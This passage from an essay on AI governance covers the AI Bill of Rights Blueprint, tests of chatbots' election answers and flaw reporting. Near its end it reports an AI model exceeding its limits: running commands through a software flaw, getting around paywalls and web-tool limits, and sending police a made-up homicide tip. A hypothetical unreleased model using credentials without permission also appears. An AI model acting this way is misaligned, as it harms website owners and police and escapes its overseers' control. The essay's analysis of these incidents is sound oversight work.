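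Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, recall learning of He Jiankui's experiment when they arrived in Hong Kong for an international summit on genome editing. They had invited him to speak there, without knowing about the experiment, as part of a discussion that had been going on since 2015. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?*, point out that he had attended several meetings on the ethics of such editing and cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies in support of his work. If they are right, the ethical debate may have encouraged him.

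Even on Nelson's account, the value of quick condemnation depends on the kind of harm. It could not help the twins, although it might have discouraged imitators. It could help more with a chatbot, because many other teenagers are using the same product, and a company condemned immediately after the first death might change it before the second. It would be useless after an irreversible catastrophe, so an ELSI program would have to influence what developers do beforehand, which is where the gene-editing example is weakest.

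Nerlich supports the proposal but sees three difficulties that genomics didn't have to the same degree: private companies control AI, it develops very fast, and important choices about values are made in mathematics that few people can follow. She writes that most public engagement with AI so far has concerned applications and interfaces, while technical experts keep control of the core design.

Private control also raises the question of who would pay. Governments funded the Human Genome Project and could reserve part of the money, but they don't control the budgets of AI companies. In the podcast, Nelson said she did not expect the United States to pass a law requiring companies to involve the public. She appealed instead to their concern for their reputations, asking whether a company wanted to be known for harming people or for consulting them. That concern seems a much weaker guarantee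 than 5 percent of a budget.

### A companion chatbot and an unreleased model

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot, and a lonely 15-year-old who talks to it every night comes to harm after it encourages thoughts of suicide. The first question is whether the Blueprint covers the chatbot. The company might argue that it is entertainment and doesn't affect anyone's rights or access to services. If the teenager was using it in place of a therapist, that is a good reason to reject the company's argument.

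The first protection then fits the case well. The developer should have asked parents, teenagers and clinicians what could go wrong, and tested the product in long conversations with distressed users. The protection extends to unintended uses, so it would apply even if the developer never meant the chatbot for therapy. The developer should also have caught early warnings through monitoring and been ready to withdraw the product. Nelson's idea of thick alignment, which involves affected people before release, would require much the same.

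The other four help less. Protection from discrimination matters only if the chatbot serves some groups worse, such as by missing signs of distress in one dialect. Privacy matters a great deal because the teenager has told the chatbot things nobody else knows. But it also complicates monitoring, since the company can't notice a crisis without some way of examining the conversations. Notice would probably change little because the teenager already knows the friend is software. The right to reach a person seems designed for someone disputing a decision, such as a refused loan. A company could adapt it by passing a user in danger to a trained counselor, but a teenager attached to the chatbot may never ask for one.

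Now suppose a developer is still testing a powerful model when the model uses credentials without permission and changes files on the company's own servers. No customer has used the model, and no one outside the company knows what happened.

This model may not be covered either. The test concerns potential effects on the public, and a model capable of this might later do serious damage, so arguably part of the first protection applies. Under it, the developer should identify risks before deployment and, having found one here, should consider not releasing the model. But the Blueprint treats deployment as the point at which danger reaches people, and a model with access to a company's servers can do damage before then.

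Data privacy applies if the files contain customers' information. Protection from discrimination doesn't clearly apply. Notice and explanation would not require the company to report the incident, because the model has not contributed to a decision about anyone. The human fallback doesn't fit, since no member of the public could opt out or complain. Engineers do need a reliable way to interrupt the model, but that is a technical control, and the Blueprint's fallback is for people a system has failed.

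The Working Group's proposals suit this second case better. Evaluators would look for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, qualified outsiders would have access, and incident databases would let others learn from the failure. Binding disclosure rules remain incomplete. After several incidents involving AI models in 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concluded that Europe's incident-reporting duty has key limitations and that American state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events.

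### Rights without enforcement

The two cases illustrate a general objection, that people usually claim a right after someone has violated it. When Nelson and colleagues announced the Blueprint, they dedicated it to people who had already suffered, including fathers wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition and Black patients blocked from kidney transplants by an algorithm. They also wanted "ethical forethought" at the start of design, and the first protection is clearly meant to work in advance. But before anyone suffers harm, there may be nobody in a position to complain. A regulator could demand test results at that stage, but the Blueprint did not create one.

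*Wired* immediately objected that the Blueprint lacked enforcement. As WRAL TechWire reported, the magazine called it "toothless against Big Tech," since it could change companies' behavior only through government purchasing or by helping people ask hard questions. Nelson responds that the questions matter. She describes the Blueprint as "civic infrastructure" that helps a patient stuck in an automated phone system see that it is reasonable to expect something better. She told Green that schools teach it and Harvard Business School uses it as a case study. This suggests that people read it, but does not show that any company changed a product because of it.

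The Brown Data Science Institute's *How to Govern the Future* lists the principles Nelson presented in a lecture there, including that existing laws apply to AI and that governments should write new ones where needed and revise them when they fail. Nelson also argues that governments can bargain when they buy technology. They persuaded companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines by promising to purchase them, and she thinks they could similarly ask AI suppliers for a public benefit, such as wider access to health information.

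All of these depend on who is in office. President Trump's administration has a different vision for AI, and Nelson said at a January 2026 event, recorded in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026), that it had shut down or constrained the formal regulatory tools of earlier years. She mentioned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work on fraudulent claims about AI, the Federal Trade Commission's attention to monopoly and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's work on discriminatory hiring tools. Officials had expected the Blueprint to take effect through sector-by-sector enforcement, so this loss was more serious than a change of tone in Washington.

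Nelson nevertheless rejects the word "deregulation." In an article for *Science* that month, she argued that the administration had rearranged AI regulation instead of removing it. At the event she gave examples. The government had taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, controlled exports of semiconductors, restricted visas that AI researchers might need, and chosen which research to fund. It had also tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI, including one failed attempt in Congress. She considers this the heaviest intervention by any administration on any issue in a generation, made without the public notice, comment periods and judicial review that come with formal rules.

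The description is persuasive, but her claim about judicial review is too broad, since people can sometimes challenge executive action in court. Some of these tools also predate 2025, and Nelson acknowledged that the Biden administration also cared about control of the minerals that AI hardware needs. Government purchasing, the tool she prefers, can itself steer AI without a new regulation. The Blueprint never went through formal rulemaking either, though its authors consulted widely and it imposed no requirements.

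If Nelson is right, a government that says it cannot or should not steer AI is steering it anyway, which makes that claim look weak. But this steering doesn't necessarily protect anyone. A government stake in Intel does not give a rejected job applicant an explanation, and export controls would not require a developer to report what an unreleased model did on its servers.

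## Tests of AI systems and studies of public attention

Nelson's proposals for audits and accountability depend on outsiders being able to measure the damage AI systems do. Her lab tried to measure some of it in 2024 through the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration with the news organization Proof News that tested how AI models answered voters' questions.

### Asking AI models how to vote

On January 25, 2024, more than 40 people, including election officials from both parties, journalists and AI researchers, met at Columbia University to rate AI models' answers to election questions. Nelson, Julia Angwin and Rina Palta describe the method in Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*. They wanted to see how the models handled ordinary questions where mistakes matter, not to trick them into misbehaving.

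The organizers took questions from election offices' FAQ pages and local news, and the raters added their own. Software sent each question to GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 and Mixtral at the same time. Teams of two to six people then checked the answers and voted on four possible faults. The models gave 130 answers to 26 questions, and a majority of the team found:

- 51% inaccurate, meaning that they contained misleading or untrue information
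- 40% harmful, meaning that they encouraged harmful activities, interfered with someone's rights or falsely damaged a reputation
- 38% incomplete, meaning that they did not really answer the question or left out enough to mislead
- 13% biased, meaning that they relied on prejudice, favored one group or showed a political preference the facts didn't support

GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers inaccurate. Claude got nearly half wrong, and the other three got more than 60% wrong. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) reports that four of the five models wrongly said registration in Nevada closes weeks before an election, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. When asked where to vote in a mostly Black neighborhood of Philadelphia, Gemini answered that no voting precinct had the neighborhood's zip code.

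Raters unanimously accepted all five answers to only one question, about evidence on whether the 2020 election was stolen. The project's organizers suspected that companies had built safeguards for that topic. If so, the result modestly supports thick alignment, because the models did best where someone had foreseen what people would ask. But GPT-4 was also far more accurate overall than the other models, which suggests that ordinary technical improvement helps too.

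The 51% figure doesn't mean that half of what the models wrote was false, because raters could mark down a long answer for one dead link or wrong phone number. Raters could also see which company's model they were judging, and the teams struggled to apply the definition of bias. The questions were not a random sample of what voters ask.

More importantly, nobody followed voters who had relied on these answers, so the test shows that the answers could have made someone lose their vote, but not that anyone did. The AI Democracy Projects (2024) contrasted the "spectacular hypothetical harms" of AI with a steady erosion of the truth by small mistakes. That erosion is also partly hypothetical, because a one-day test cannot detect a cumulative effect on the public.

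Meta's spokesperson called the results "meaningless" because the project had queried Llama 2 through a developer interface, while the public would use the Meta AI chatbot. Google made a similar but milder complaint. The project replied that developers build many public apps on those interfaces. Both points are fair, and the figures are best read as describing the underlying models.

Anthropic said it would try a pop-up sending American voters to a nonpartisan website, though not for people using the developer interface. OpenAI said it would keep improving its systems. That January, it had promised to send voters to an official site, CanIVote.org, but none of GPT-4's answers mentioned the site. Mistral did not reply.

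In October the project and Factchequeado, a fact-checking group that serves Latino communities, asked five models 25 questions that an Arizona voter might have, in English and Spanish. According to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, two fact-checkers scored each answer and a third broke ties. They found inaccuracies in 52% of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones, although a summary box in the same article gives 50% and 40%. One question was about "federal only" voters, Arizonans who have not documented their citizenship and so can vote only in federal elections. When asked in Spanish, Llama 3 gave information about voting in Mexico. Each language had 125 answers, so the gap is about 11 answers, and some of it could be due to chance.

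### The same kinds of question in 2026

All of those models are now old, and newer tests suggest that accuracy has improved more than completeness. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, and none in either in early 2026. But the second round covered three states instead of six, and partway through it Google began replacing many of its summaries with lists of links, which contain little that could be false.

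ChatGPT kept answering in prose, so its results are better evidence of progress. But 89% of its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete, and only 39% of its answers mentioned the state's election website.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, produced the closest successor to the lab's tests. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, with web search on. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were unclear or left out something a voter needed, and 12% were outdated or false. GPT-5.5 did best, at 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61%.

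In Spanish, the overall figure fell to 55%, and every model did worse. With 900 answers in each language, this test was much larger than the lab's, so the earlier gap now seems less likely to be due to chance. But the researchers asked each question only once, and they deliberately chose states with changing or disputed rules, so the results probably overstate how often the models fail across the country.

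The difference between 51% and 12% can't be treated as progress, because the questions, scoring and web access all changed. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much less favorable result from Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Forum AI's questions were about the news, which may be harder to get right than registration rules.

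The institute's researchers also tried leading questions based on false claims about elections. When asked in English, the models refuted 91% of the claims and endorsed about 1%. Many of the remaining problems concerned obscure local rules. For example, every model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mismatched signature on a ballot.

### Reporting flaws from outside

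In March 2025 Nelson and about 30 co-authors published a paper proposing a system for independent reports of flaws in general-purpose AI. They wanted standard report forms, company programs that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to share reports with other developers whose systems might have the same problem. Under such a system, an outsider who noticed the Arizona error could, in principle, report it once and have several companies fix it.

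Such a system could serve both camps in the dispute. An election official who finds a model giving a wrong deadline and a researcher who finds a model evading its monitor need much the same things: someone at the company who must read their reports, protection against losing their accounts, and a way to warn other developers.

A company can immediately disclose that its model gave a wrong deadline, but publishing a way to extract weapons advice from the model could help someone use it. Staff would still have to decide which reports to handle first, so they would face a smaller version of the argument over priorities. Outsiders also can't report flaws in an unreleased model. Progress on the simpler cases seems slow too, since de la Fuente and colleagues were still asking developers in 2026 to create clearer channels for election officials and researchers.

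### Do extinction warnings distract people?

The distraction claim has at least two versions. One is that people who hear about the risk of extinction from AI worry less about discrimination or false information. The other is that institutions move money and time away from present harms. Experiments on individuals can test only the first version.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years,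 and how large its impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

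The second study had one contrary result: people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the estimate was 0.11 points higher and indistinguishable from zero. With 69 preregistered hypotheses, an occasional result like the second study's is unsurprising.

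This is fairly good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make people worry less about AI's other harms. But the three main measures were separate ratings, so participants could call everything serious, while a legislator with one afternoon for AI has to prioritize. Participants also saw only a few headlines, which is much less exposure than the months of coverage in 2023. The main results don't test Nelson's claim that extinction warnings bred distrust, since trust was not one of the three outcomes.

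### Money and legislative time

Lazar and Nelson's 2023 complaint was about institutions. They said companies were funding AI safety research while cutting trust and safety teams. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks from human-like AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are being diverted.

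Events in 2023 offer a rough check on whether warnings about extinction drew attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's institute DAIR, which both focus on present harms, received major foundation grants that year. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without giving a timeline. Google searches for algorithmic bias and for several prominent critics held steady or rose after that spring's coverage of extinction risk.

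The Bletchley summit is the best evidence on the other side. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government said that other international and domestic processes were better suited to addressing present harms. That is a reasonable division of labor if those processes get enough time and money.

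All of this happened while interest in AI generally was growing after the release of ChatGPT. Funding for work on present harms could have risen and still been lower than it would have been without the extinction warnings. A proper test would require following the same funders or legislative committees over several years and finding an event that increased talk of extinction without increasing interest in AI generally.

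*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the causal argument step by step. One version holds that extinction talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which made people more worried about extinction. Even if extinction talk did bring in money, that wouldn't show that anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper offers more support for the complaint that technology executives distract from present harms, because those who resist regulation while proposing to regulate themselves could well do so. This complaint is close to Gebru's criticism, and it depends on how executives use the warnings about extinction.

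### Whether the line still holds

The distraction claim also depends on present and future harms being separate enough to compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) challenges this by arguing that damage from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. A country whose citizens no longer trust official information might respond badly to a pandemic, for example. The paper proposes such mechanisms without estimating how likely they are, so a funder can't use it to work out how much election research would reduce the risk of extinction.

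Experts' priorities don't divide neatly between present harms and existential risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by centralization of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. Because the experts could choose only three areas, the survey is a better guide to their priorities than separate ratings, though it leaves out dangers expected after 2030.

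Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude that are hard to classify as either present harms or existential risks. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

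IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. A false tip is a present harm because police may waste time on it. It is also a small example of what alignment researchers worry about, which is a model doing something its developer did not intend.

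Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. In its assessment of those incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. But Claude stayed within the exercises it had been given, did not hide evidence and sometimes tried to stop. The company thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic was judging its own product, and in October it withheld the names of the affected organizations, which makes its account of the impact harder to check.

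METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

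The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. The review supports Nelson's demand for independent testing, because readers of Anthropic's conclusion alone would not have learned how much it depended on the models' limits. It also gives people worried about catastrophe a reason to want better technical methods.

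The incidents and the review reveal little about extinction. A model that sends a false tip has overstepped its instructions, but this doesn't show that it has a lasting goal of its own or could resist people who tried to shut it down. The small impact also doesn't show that a more capable model would do equally little damage. Jurkovic and colleagues judged catastrophic risk from particular models at a particular time, not the chance that some future system will kill everyone.

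The evaluators' main reason for reassurance may not last, either. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after an assessment with much greater access, they again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. If models speed up the development of more capable successors, evaluators will have less time to repeat the assessment before it goes out of date.
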